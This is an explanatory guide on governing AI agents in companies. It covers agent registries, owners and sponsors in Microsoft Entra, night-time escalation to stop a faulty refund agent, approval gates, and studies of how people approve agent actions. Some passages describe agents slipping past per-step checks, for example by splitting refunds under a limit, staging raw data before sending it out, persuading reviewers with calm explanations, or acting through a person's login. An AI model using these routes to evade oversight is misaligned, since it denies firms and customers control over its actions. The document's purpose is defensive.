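Microsoft's *Simplifying agent management with Agent 365* (2026) announced that Microsoft would retire the pages for its separate Entra registry from 1 May and make Agent 365 the single place for managing agents. Administrators can use Agent 365 to approve requests, install an agent for users, or block it across the organisation. The list of requests also has a state for pending updates, according to Microsoft, so an approved agent can return to the approval gate.

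What a block covers depends on the kind of agent. When Microsoft published its notice *Manage SharePoint agents in Copilot Control System*, blocking an agent attached to SharePoint, its system for sharing files within a company, stopped people from using the agent in Copilot Chat but not in SharePoint, OneDrive or Teams. Microsoft may have closed this gap since, but an administrator should still try to open a blocked agent everywhere staff could use it.

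Disabling the agent's identity in Entra goes further, because it prevents the agent from signing in to Entra or any connected application, wherever people use the agent. But it works only for an agent that has its own identity. The invoice agent signed in as the clerk, so it had no identity of its own to disable.

Microsoft also lets a firm set rules that block all agent identities or allow only chosen ones. It warns that blocking them all could break existing agents and push teams towards ordinary application accounts, which make agents harder to recognise.

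### A catalogue or a control

A catalogue lists which agents exist and which are approved. A registry controls access only if some system checks it before giving an agent a key or carrying out its request. AWS's product is a catalogue. Vault's registry controls some of what registered agents can access, but has no control over unregistered agents. Agent 365 can serve as a catalogue or control access, depending on the agent and the firm's settings.

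A catalogue is still worth having. In a statement AWS published, Southwest Airlines' chief information officer says the company had dozens of agents and tools spread across teams with no shared record, and that its developers now find approved ones in seconds instead of rebuilding them. She is a customer quoted in a supplier's launch announcement, and she gives no figures for the savings. A catalogue would also let a clerk who receives a strange request from "refund-household" look it up.

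To test whether its registry controls agents or only catalogues them, the firm can withdraw approval from a harmless one, such as an agent that summarises meetings. If the agent is still producing summaries a day later, the registry only catalogues it, however careful the review was.

A registry that controls access can also do damage when an entry is wrong. If the refund agent's approval expires on 4 November because nobody renewed it while the manager was on holiday, customers stop getting refunds the next morning. The firm should warn the owner and her deputy a month before an approval expires, and let a named person extend it for a week while someone completes the review.

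## Assigning an owner who can be reached and can stop the agent

The refund agent's registry entry lists the manager of the refunds team as its owner and her deputy as the backup. Suppose that at 2 a.m., while both are asleep, a new version of the agent starts paying every refund twice. They are the right people to decide what the agent should do, but neither agreed to answer the phone at night.

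### Three duties in one field

An "owner" field usually covers three duties that may need different people.

| Duty | What it takes | Who does it for the refund agent | What happens if nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether the agent should exist and what it may do | Knowledge of the job and authority over it | The manager of the refunds team | The agent keeps running after the firm has stopped needing it |
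| Running it technically | Access to its settings, keys and versions | Two developers | Faults go unrepaired, and nobody can safely restart it |
| Answering an alert at night | A phone that rings, and the power to stop the agent | The engineer on call | The agent carries on until morning |

One person can hold all three roles if she understands both the work and the agent's setup, can switch the agent off herself, and would notice trouble before the agent did much harm. An analyst who built an agent to summarise her team's meetings probably qualifies, because a bad summary does little harm if nobody catches it until morning. The owner of an agent that files invoices could also qualify if the agent runs only while she is at her desk.

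The refund agent doesn't, since customers complain at all hours. At night it pays about 20 refunds an hour, averaging $45, so paying each of them twice wastes $900 an hour. If the manager discovers the fault at 8:30, it has cost the firm $5,850. (These figures are invented, as are all the firm's figures and times below.)

### Owners, sponsors and managers in Microsoft Entra

Microsoft Entra Agent ID, the part of Microsoft's identity system that handles agents, separates the business decisions from the technical work. Microsoft defines three roles:

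| | Sponsor | Owner | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main job | Decides whether the agent is still needed and justifies its access | Looks after its settings and credentials | Answers for the agent within the firm's hierarchy |
| Required when someone creates an agent identity | Yes | No | No |
| Who can hold the role | People and some kinds of group | People and software accounts, but no groups | Individual people |
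| Can disable the agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can switch it back on | No, under the wording of September 2026 | Yes | No |

None of these roles requires its holder to respond within a set time. Microsoft expects sponsors to help during a security incident by judging whether the agent's behaviour is normal and authorising a suspension, but a sponsor who can't be reached can't do either.

If a person creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, Entra makes that person the sponsor. Entra doesn't do this for administrators who hold an agent role, because they might become responsible for every agent they set up. Software that creates an agent identity without a person involved has to name a sponsor.

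The default puts a name in the field, but often the wrong one. A developer who creates the refund agent becomes accountable for the decision to pay refunds automatically, which isn't hers to make. Microsoft expects the creator to sponsor an agent before publication, and expects the team using the agent to take over afterwards. The invented firm makes that change at the deployment gate, where the reviewer won't approve an agent until someone from the business has accepted responsibility for it.

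The owner field may be empty, or it may contain a software account, which Microsoft allows so that another service can manage agents automatically. A firm that counts how many of its agents have an owner would then include some owned by a program, which can't be reached by phone.

Microsoft's documentation has been inconsistent about whether sponsors can restart an agent they have disabled. At the start of September 2026, its description of the roles said that sponsors could enable agents, but also that owners, unlike sponsors, could re-enable them. Entradiff, a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, records the correction in *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers*, which says that sponsors can disable an agent but need an owner or administrator to re-enable it. Microsoft made the same change to its instructions for users on 4 September, according to Entradiff's *Manage Agent Identities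 End User* (2026). But a Microsoft overview has said that sponsors can both enable and disable agents. A firm should check the current text and then test whether a sponsor can restart a harmless agent.

The corrected rule suits an emergency because a sponsor who stops the refund agent by mistake delays some refunds, while one who restarts it too early may cause more refunds to be paid twice. The PRA's rules for trading firms similarly allow only people with the proper authority to order a restart. But if the agent has no technical owner, only an administrator can restart it, so the invented firm requires two owners even though Entra requires none.

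HashiCorp's Vault requires that the agent in a registry record has an existing identity and a name that is unique within its part of the installation. The owner field is optional and has no conditions on what it contains, so a firm could enter a team that closed last year. An Entra sponsor, by contrast, must be an account or group that exists in the system, and can disable the agent.

### A person, a team or a rota

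Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for a named person as the owner, while IMDA accepts a department. A named person works better for decisions. If the whole refunds team owned the $200 limit, a request to raise it could go unanswered because each member assumed that someone else had replied.

A single named person is a poor choice for receiving alerts, because someone who works 40 hours a week is working for less than a quarter of its 168 hours, even before counting holidays. An on-call rota, a schedule that makes one person at a time responsible for alerts, covers the remaining hours.

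| | Named person | Whole team | On-call rota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding on limits | One person answers | Members may leave it to each other | The engineer on duty has no say over refunds |
| An alert at 2 a.m. | Works only if she wakes up | Everyone gets it and perhaps nobody acts | One person has to answer |
| When someone leaves | The role is vacant | The others remain | The schedule needs a new name |
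| Knowledge of the agent | Usually the most | Varies | Often very little |

The firm could cover the whole registry with one rota of six engineers, each on call for a week at a time. Most of them will never have heard of the agent they are called about, so each entry needs a link to half a page of instructions covering what the agent does, how to stop it and what breaks when it stops.

In Entra, a group can sponsor an agent, so everyone on a rota can have the power to stop it. Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities* says that all the group's direct members have the sponsor's rights. An agent can have up to 100 sponsors, including at most five groups, but with that many it could be unclear who decides. The invented firm lists two sponsors, the refunds manager by name and the rota as a group, and notes in its registry that the manager makes the decisions.

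Since May, any group newly assigned as an agent's sponsor has had to be either a Microsoft 365 group or a dynamic group, whose members the system selects by a rule. Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026) explains that searches for whoever is responsible for an agent must be fast and reliable, and that these groups are best suited to them.

The firm should keep everyone on the rota in a Microsoft 365 group permanently and use its paging software to select whom to call. A dynamic group could use a rule to admit only whoever is on duty, but Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* warns that a change can take up to 24 hours to affect a sponsor's rights. An engineer who came on duty at 6 p.m. for one night might be unable to stop an agent until her shift was over.

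### From the first page to a stopped agent

The invented firm's alert path has three steps. If nobody answers the first two pages, the refund agent stops after 25 minutes.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2:00 | Monitoring software detects double payments and pages the engineer on call |
| 2:10 | She hasn't answered, so the software pages a backup engineer |
| 2:20 | He hasn't answered either, so it pages the central operations team, which works through the night |
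| 2:25 | The team disables the agent's identity and leaves the refunds manager a message |

At $15 a minute, the double payments cost the firm $375 instead of $5,850. The central team must be able to stop the agent without anyone's permission. If it has to phone the refunds manager first, the escalation still depends on someone who is asleep.

An engineer can also respond to an alert without stopping anything, as OpenAI's on-call staff did on 27 June. The hypothetical firm therefore gives the engineer who responds 15 minutes to stop the agent or write down why it can safely continue. If the engineer does neither, the central team stops the agent.

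This makes the worst case longer than the table suggests. If the backup engineer answers just before 2:20 and then does nothing, his time runs out at 2:35 and the central team stops the agent at 2:40. The loss is then $600. A firm can compare that with the most it is willing to lose:

longest acceptable delay = acceptable loss / loss per minute

If the firm will accept a loss of $500, it has about 33 minutes, so 40 minutes is too long. Cutting each ten-minute wait to five minutes reduces the worst case to 30 minutes and $450.

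Some agents can do damage faster than any alert can reach a person. An agent with permission to delete customer records could remove 4,000 of them before the first phone rings. The firm has to hold deletions for approval, or have software stop the agent automatically and then page someone.

Microsoft gives administrators similar advice about agents built on its developer platform, Foundry. During an active security threat or policy violation, they should stop the agent first, then tell the people responsible for it. If an agent is misbehaving without creating a security risk, they should contact those people first and stop the agent only if it is actively doing harm. For unexpected costs, they should consider stopping the agent only if the costs are critical and nobody responds.

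These categories are sensible but hard to apply at 2:20 a.m., when double refunds could be a bug or fraud. The central team can more easily judge which mistake the firm could correct. The refunds team can pay a late refund later that morning, so the central team stops the refund agent whenever it is in doubt. The decision is harder for an agent that screens orders for fraud, because stopping it might let bad orders through. Its instructions therefore have to include what the team should do instead.

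The central team also needs working permissions in place before it has to stop an agent at night. An administrator's role in Entra doesn't automatically include access to the cloud resources on which Foundry agents run. Global Administrators, who hold the most senior role, can grant themselves that access, but AI Administrators can't. If an AI Administrator can't reach the agent's owner either, Microsoft's advice is to go to a Global Administrator, which at night means waking another person. Microsoft suggests permissions that the holder activates when needed and that then expire. The firm could arrange these for the night team in advance.

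Some of the available controls also stop less than their names suggest:

- Blocking a Foundry agent in the Microsoft 365 admin centre hides it from users in Teams and Copilot, but it keeps working everywhere else.
- "Stop" makes an agent unavailable everywhere, but in Foundry it works only on agents that developers have published as applications.
- Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* also describes access policies that cover a whole organisation. Policies aimed at agent identities don't apply when an agent acts on behalf of a signed-in user, according to Entradiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*.

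The half-page of instructions should therefore name the control that stops that particular agent, and paging drills will show whether it does.

### How quickly agents lose their owners

Suppose the firm admits all 30 agents from its search, so that its registry lists 240, each with one owner. If 20% of owners leave or change jobs in a year, 48 agents lose their owner, or four a month. The firm checks every quarter and replaces any missing owner on the spot. An agent then waits up to three months for a new owner, and a month and a half on average:

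average number of orphaned agents = agents losing an owner per month × average wait in months = 4 × 1.5 = 6

The number rises from zero just after each review to 12 just before the next.

| How the firm replaces owners | Average wait | Orphaned agents at any time, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly review | 6 months | 24 |
| Quarterly review, plus a month to find each successor | 2.5 months | 10 |
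| Quarterly review | 1.5 months | 6 |
| Monthly review | 0.5 months | 2 |

Without any reviews, about 117 of the 240 agents would have lost their original owner after three years.

More frequent reviews help, but the firm can also name many successors before an owner's last day, because most people give notice. It can do this by making the handover of agents part of leaving a job, as it presumably already does with laptops. If that works for 36 of the 48, only one agent a month would lose its owner unexpectedly. With quarterly reviews, at any time an average of 1.5 agents would have no owner.

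The losses may be spread unevenly around the average. If 12 managers own 20 agents each, only two or three managers leave in a typical year, but 20 agents lose their owner each time.

Assigning a second owner makes an agent much less likely to be left without one, provided the two owners leave independently of each other. If each owner has a 5% chance of leaving in a quarter, the chance of losing both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Across 240 agents, an average of 0.6 would be left without an owner each quarter, instead of 12 with single owners. The firm still has to replace missing owners at every review, and with 480 names to keep current, about 24 need replacing each quarter.

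People on the same team often leave their roles at the same time, though. A reorganisation could move both the refunds manager and her deputy in the same week. If losing one owner meant a 40% chance of losing the other in the same quarter, 4.8 agents would lose both on average. A backup from another department is less likely to leave at the same time as the owner but will know less about refunds.

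### Transfers, expiry dates and inactivity rules

Software can do some of this work between reviews. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* describes Entra as automatically transferring a sponsor's role to their manager when the sponsor leaves the organisation. However, Microsoft's instructions for Entra's lifecycle workflows, which run set tasks when staff join, move or leave, list the transfer as a task that an administrator selects. The workflows can also email the manager and any co-sponsors. A firm shouldn't assume that the transfer will happen, especially when a sponsor changes jobs without leaving.

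Even when the transfer works, it may give the agent an owner who knows nothing about it. If the refunds manager resigns, the head of customer service becomes the refund agent's sponsor. He may not know its limits, or even that he is now responsible for it. If he doesn't take it on, the agent is still an orphan, but it is harder to find because its sponsor field is filled and it won't appear in a report on agents without sponsors.

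The invented firm treats each transfer as temporary. If the new sponsor doesn't accept the agent or name someone else within 30 days, the firm suspends it. With four transfers a month, about four agents would be waiting at any time if everyone used the full 30 days. For a Foundry agent, Microsoft suggests checking the activity log to see who has managed it recently. That person may be a better successor than someone chosen from the organisation chart.

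The workflow tasks cover only sponsors. If the last developer who owns the refund agent leaves, its sponsor can still stop it, but only an administrator can restart it. Entra also allows guests from outside the organisation, such as contractors, to be sponsors, but a guest may have no manager on record to take over.

An expiry date ends an agent's access even if the sponsor has left, nobody has noticed, and the warning goes unseen. But an agent with a six-month expiry date would keep its access for three months on average after losing its owner, and for six at worst. The date also covers only the permissions the firm attached it to, so an agent may keep others it inherited from its blueprint. And a busy sponsor may simply request an extension every time.

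Inactivity rules catch agents that are no longer in use. Entradiff describes a preview feature in Entra that notifies an agent's owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. Administrators have to turn it on, and they can choose who gets the notice if nobody else is available. That fallback is important because the owner role is optional, so an agent may not have one.

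The rule would never catch an orphaned refund agent, because that agent runs every day. It could also disable an agent that the firm still needs. Quarter-ends are usually 91 or 92 days apart, so an agent that runs only at quarter-end could lose its access a day or two before its next job. An agent that runs once a year would fail on day 365, and the firm would have 90 days from then to re-enable it before Entra deleted it.

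A firm can also ask owners to confirm regularly that they still want their agents. In May, a Microsoft employee answering a question on an event page (Emily_Perina, 2026) said that firms had to run such reviews by hand. Microsoft has since documented a preview of policies that require periodic confirmation and a minimum number of sponsors, with grace periods and penalties for agents that don't comply. Because people can click "confirm" without looking, a firm could also ask a question such as "What was this agent's largest refund last month?" This takes a little longer to answer, but the answer shows whether the owner can still see what the agent does.

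Microsoft's *Configure and Apply Agent Lifecycle Management* warns that "a lifecycle policy without enforcement is a document". Enforcement was limited in Microsoft's own console when the company introduced its list of ownerless Copilot agents in August 2025. Administrators could block or delete only those built with two particular tools, and they could not assign new owners until at least October.

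### Blame without control

A named owner also gives the firm someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined well-known accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person is blamed for something an automated system did, despite having little control over it. In her metaphor, the nearest human protects the technology by absorbing the blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

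The blog Memex names three cases she had in mind: the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France flight and the safety driver in an Uber self-driving car. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) says that American airline pilots also bear responsibility when something goes wrong, even if they had only partial control of the aircraft.

The refunds manager could end up in this position. Suppose a supplier changes the refund agent's model without notice, and the agent starts accepting obviously false complaints. The firm loses $30,000, and the review finds her name in the owner field. She didn't know about the change and had no access to the model's settings. A sponsor in Entra is also, by design, accountable for an agent without having technical control of it. She can disable the agent, but that helps only if she learns in time that something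 is wrong.

This is a serious objection to only filling in an owner field. Leaving the field blank would be worse, because the agent would have the same fault and nobody would be responsible for stopping it. The firm also has to give the owner what the job requires. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish whether a system can be stopped from whether people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it.

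For the refunds manager, information means seeing the payment log and hearing about every change to the agent. Authority means being able to disable the agent or refuse a new version without asking anyone. Independence is easy to overlook, but she lacks it if her bonus depends on keeping the cost of handling refunds low, because she then has a reason to leave a cheap but careless agent running.

If owners spend half an hour a month on each agent, 240 agents take 120 hours a month, about three-quarters of one full-time job. Split evenly among 50 owners, that is 2.4 hours each. A senior manager who has inherited 40 agents through automatic transfers would need 20 hours a month, and almost certainly doesn't have that much time.

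The comparison with pilots fits the engineer on call much better than the refunds manager. The manager sets the agent's limits in advance and can take a week to think about them, while the engineer has 15 minutes to judge a system she didn't design. She is also the last person who could have prevented the loss, which makes her easy to blame.

Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Toyota's rule that any production-line worker can pull a cord to stop the whole factory without being punished. The invented firm gives its engineers the same protection when they stop an agent in good faith. Without it, an engineer who isn't sure about an alert at 2 a.m. has a good reason to wait for someone else to decide.

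Owners should answer for their decisions, but they also need protection. Rosenbacke and colleagues say a review should judge the decision, not its outcome, by asking what evidence people had and whether anyone answered the warnings. By that standard, the refunds manager did wrong if a clerk reported false complaints in March and she never replied, but not if nobody told her about the new model. They compare a badly designed rule to one that leads a surgeon to refuse the sickest patients to keep his death rate down. If a firm punished owners for every bad outcome, staff would avoid owning any agent that did important work, and some would stop registering theirs.

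The invented firm therefore asks each proposed owner to accept the role in writing and lets them refuse. A refusal usually comes with a reason, such as "I can't see its logs" or "I already have 15 of these", and the firm has to deal with that reason before putting the agent into use.

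## Connecting the approval gate to the registry

The refund agent now has an approved registry entry and owners who have agreed to be accountable for it. Neither affects a payment unless a system checks the entry before sending the money.

### One refund request, step by step

A customer writes that a $350 dinner service arrived in pieces, and the agent prepares a refund. The firm has put its check in a gateway, a program that sits between its agents and the payment system. (The case is invented, as are all the firm's figures below.)

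1. The agent presents its key, and the gateway looks up the identity, "refund-household", in the registry. If the registry doesn't list an identity, the gateway refuses the request and reports the account to the security team.
2. The gateway checks that the agent's state is "approved" and that its expiry date hasn't passed.
3. It checks that version 14, the approved one, is making the request.
4. It compares the request with the tools and data in the entry, which include refund payments.
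5. The amount determines what happens next. The gateway would pay a $45 refund immediately, but it holds this one because it is above $200.
6. The request appears in the refunds team's queue. A clerk reads the complaint, looks at the photographs and approves the refund.
7. The gateway pays that refund once and marks the approval as used.

The gateway can't rely on the agent to report its own version. The firm's release process therefore issues a new key with each approved version and cancels the old one, so version 15 has no working key until someone approves it.

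The clerk's approval covers one order, one amount and one card. If it covered any refund by this agent, the agent could get approval for $350 and pay $3,500. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, propose an approval screen that shows the exact action and a system that checks the action again if any detail changes after the review. The approval also expires after 15 minutes. Otherwise the agent could get approval at 10:00, stall because of a fault, and pay at 11:00, after a colleague had refunded the customer by phone.

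*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) sets out rules for approval requests in a harness, the software that runs a model's tools. Each answer has to match a particular request. Stopping the agent must withdraw every open request, so a later approval has no effect. Without this rule, if the engineer on call stopped the refund agent at 2 a.m. with six refunds in the queue, a clerk who arrived at 8:30 could approve them, and the payments might go out. The harness should also put its own reason for the hold above the agent's explanation, because a model can write a calm description of a dangerous command.

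Checking requests one at a time can miss harm that builds up over several steps. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine. Similarly, the refund agent could pay one customer four refunds of $190, each below the $200 limit. The firm can catch this by comparing the customer's total for the week with the limit.

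### Where to put the check

| Place | What it can check | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Agent platform | The agent's version, its instructions and each tool it tries to use | Agents built elsewhere; users may be able to switch the check off |
| Tool gateway | Every request that passes through it, from any platform | Agents that connect to a system directly |
| Credential store | Whether an agent may have a key | What the agent does with the key; agents that use a person's password |
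| Target system, such as the payment system | Every request, including those from people and shadow agents | The agent's earlier steps; all other systems |

The agent platform is the easiest place to start, because many platforms already ask for approval. But their gates vary in quality. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems, compared them with five commercial agents, and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

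A tool gateway covers several platforms at once, but it needs information about what each tool does. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built one in which a language model reads a tool's name and description and labels it as, for example, spending money or deleting something. In a simulation where a rule banned a given kind of action, the gateway failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to a person changed those figures to 11% and 7%. Yan concludes that the labelling isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. A firm with a registry can have a person label each tool when the agent passes the deployment gate.

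A credential store grants or refuses access before the agent acts. In HashiCorp's Vault, an agent with no ceiling in its registry record can't do anything on a person's behalf, which is a safe default. But once an agent has a one-hour key to the payment system, it can use that key to issue 20 refunds or 2,000.

The invented firm combines the last three. Only the gateway can get keys to the payment system from the credential store, so an agent that tries to bypass the gateway has no key. The payment system also has its own gate for refunds above $200, but an agent using a clerk's login can still pay smaller ones.

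### Should owners approve their own agents' actions?

The refunds manager knows what her agent is for, can judge an unusual request quickly, and can stop the agent if something looks wrong. She also wants refunds to go out on time, and she proposed the $200 limit. If she could both raise the limit and approve payments, she could invent a complaint and pay herself the refund.

Ordinary refunds aren't much of a problem, because a clerk can compare each one with a complaint and an order. The firm needs a stricter rule for actions that benefit the owner, affect another team or are hard to undo:

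| Request | Who approves |
|---|---|
| A $350 refund | Any clerk on the refunds team |
| A goodwill payment the agent doesn't normally make | The refunds manager |
| Deleting 4,000 old customer records | The agent's owner and the database administrator |
| Any payment to the owner or her own staff | Someone who doesn't report to her |

Trading firms in the EU likewise need two sign-offs to send an order that their controls have blocked.

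Requiring two approvals makes delays more likely. If each approver independently answers 80% of requests in time, both answer in time for only 64% of requests. The firm should require two approvals only for the few actions that justify it.

### How much reviewing the firm can do

Suppose all 240 agents in the registry make five requests a day and each takes two minutes to review:

240 agents × 5 requests × 2 minutes = 2,400 minutes, or 40 hours a day

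Reviewing all 1,200 requests would take five people a full working day. If the firm sends only the riskiest tenth to people, the 120 reviews take four hours in total.

This works only if the firm can tell which requests are risky. Over ten working days the agents make 12,000 requests. Suppose 20 of them are bad, and 15 of those are among the 1,200 that go to people. If reviewers catch 90% of the bad requests they see, they stop 13 or 14 of the 20, or about 68%. Reviewing all 12,000 would stop 18 if the reviewers stayed as careful, but they would probably be less careful with ten times the work. If their catch rate fell below 68%, the firm would stop more bad requests by reviewing only the riskiest tenth.

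To find out what its sorting misses, the firm can have someone check 1% of the remaining requests after they go through. That is about 11 a day and takes roughly 20 minutes.

The firm could save time by reviewing faster. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers took a median of 16 seconds to decide when they saw only a short description, and 33 to 39 seconds when they also saw the user's instructions and the agent's earlier steps. At 33 seconds each, the firm's 1,200 daily requests would take 11 hours instead of 40. But even with that extra information, the volunteers approved between a quarter and a third of the unsafe requests.

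### When nobody answers in time

Some requests will get no answer because the approver is at lunch or asleep. Suppose reviewers answer 80% of requests within the time limit and catch 90% of the bad ones they see. Suppose also that bad requests are no more likely than good ones to go unanswered.

| If no decision arrives | Bad actions stopped | Legitimate requests stalled |
|---|---|---|
| The action proceeds (fail open) | 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% | None |
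| The gate blocks the action (fail closed) | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 92% | 20% |

Over ten working days, 240 of the 1,200 requests in the queue go unanswered. On average, three of these are bad and 237 are legitimate, so failing closed delays 79 good requests for each extra bad one it stops. If each delay costs the firm $5 in complaints and staff time, failing closed is worthwhile when a bad action costs more than 79 × $5, or $395. Deleting customer records by mistake would cost far more than that, but a wrong $350 refund would cost less, so on these figures the firm should let unanswered refunds through.

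But someone who learns that the gate opens after 30 minutes can send false complaints at 3 a.m., making bad requests more likely than good ones to go unanswered. So the firm makes the refund gate fail closed and adds a backup approver. If the backup answers 80% of the requests the first approver doesn't, only 4% go unanswered, or about five a day. The gate then stops 90.4% of bad actions, slightly less than the 92% it would stop without the backup. The rate falls because the backup approves some bad requests that would otherwise have been blocked for lack of an answer.

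A gate can also wait indefinitely. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* reports that four of the five harnesses tested do this. No bad action gets through unapproved, but the customer's refund may wait for days unnoticed. A time limit avoids that, but the gate needs to return a "no answer" result when it expires, or the agent may mistake the silence for a refusal and give up on a legitimate refund.

A gate has a similar choice when it lacks information. Hossain and colleagues tested an automatic monitor that can return "unknown" as well as "allowed" or "violation". When the monitor's records were incomplete, blocking the unknown cases cut the share of legitimate tasks an agent completed to 77%. They suggest sending those cases to a person instead, with a note of what is missing.

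### How delay pushes people around the gate

Suppose the accounts clerk has a registered agent whose requests stall one time in five, and the quarter ends tomorrow. Her own login still works immediately, and she could connect another agent to it in a few minutes, creating a new shadow agent at the firm.

The gate can stop only the actions that reach it, so failing closed loses its advantage if it causes enough risky actions to bypass the gate. With the figures above, that happens when about 22% of risky actions bypass it, since 0.78 × 92% is about 72%.

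Evidence from coding tools suggests that people avoid approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents that work with files. In 80 of them, users had switched on a mode that approves everything because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. Because the sample consists of problem reports, it can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

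Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that 25% of interactive sessions with its coding agent start with permission checks turned off, and that 62% of users have at some point used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that such standing permissions silently widen what the agent may do.

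These users switched off checks in a tool they already had, and none of these sources shows people moving to an unregistered agent. The firm can look for that by comparing the number of new shadow agents found in departments that get quick answers to their requests with the number found in departments that wait.

### How people treat approval prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. The company's August figure was 97%. Most of the commands are probably safe, so these rates don't prove that people are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are willing to refuse some things. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because it is dangerous.

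Anthropic's experiment is more informative. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

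The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a dangerous command couldn't hurt them. Anthropic was also using the results to justify a change to its product. Still, even if careful people on real projects did three times as well, they would catch only about 40%.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 practitioners. Of these, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate their care in a survey. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so their attention seems to vary with risk.

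According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an earlier Anthropic study found that new Claude Code users let everything through automatically in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, the figure was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That works for code, which users can often restore, but less well for a payment that has already gone out.

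Yan studied people outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Yan compared three designs:

| Design | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18 | 59.6% |
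| A model allows some actions and passes on the rest, including all seven unrequested ones | 10 | 53.9% |
| The person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Participants who could set rules chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve every action. Fewer prompts didn't make these participants more careful. But a session of 18 actions is probably too short to cause much fatigue, and Yan put some later recruits directly in the rule-setting group instead of assigning them randomly.

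The 80 volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment made 12 decisions each, half of them on unsafe requests. They saw one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The exact action, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% |
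| The same facts, organised around what the action would cause | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Only 20 people saw each screen, and the difference between the last two rows could be chance.

People in the experiments by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues caught far more of the bad requests than Anthropic's testers did. One likely reason is that 39% of requests were bad in Yan's study and 50% in Hossain and colleagues', while each of Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command, sometimes after dozens of harmless prompts. The tasks and participants also differed, so the comparison is rough. But bad requests are also rare in a company's queue, so it probably resembles Anthropic's test more closely.

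The 90% catch rate in the invented firm's calculations is therefore optimistic. With a catch rate of 13.6%, a gate that fails open stops about 11% of bad actions. A gate that fails closed stops about 31%, mostly by blocking requests that nobody answered.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people supervising an agent that works for them, and much of it from coding. Nobody in these studies was responsible for all of a company's agents. Reviewing is part of a refunds clerk's job, and a refusal doesn't interrupt her work as it would for a programmer who wants to finish a task. But she sees almost the same form all day, so her attention may fade faster.

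### Asking less often

Anthropic's solution is to let software make most of the decisions. Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. It allows actions that only read files, and it allows edits inside the user's project because the user can review and reverse them. For everything else, a classifier model decides whether to allow or block the action.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving an action. A fast first check blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second check reviews what the first one blocked. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the second check reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, it raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

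In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that testers approved, while testers rejected only six that it allowed. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone.

After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user what to do. If the agent is running unattended, it shuts down instead. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

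This evidence supports sending the invented firm's reviewers only the riskiest tenth of its 12,000 requests, even apart from the time saved. One request in 80 is bad in that tenth, compared with one in 600 overall, and reviewers may stay more alert when they find something wrong every few days.

Besides asking the clerk less often, the gate needs a screen that helps her decide, since even Anthropic's fresh testers caught only 17%. For the $350 refund, it can show the agent's approved purpose from the registry, the complaint, the photographs and everything the firm has already refunded to that customer. The gate can reject a request that clearly breaks a rule, such as a refund on a 120-day-old order, without asking her.

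IMDA's May edition suggests monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. If a clerk approves every refund, the agent may be making good decisions, but if she also takes only four seconds over each one, she probably isn't looking at the photographs.

### Emergency exceptions

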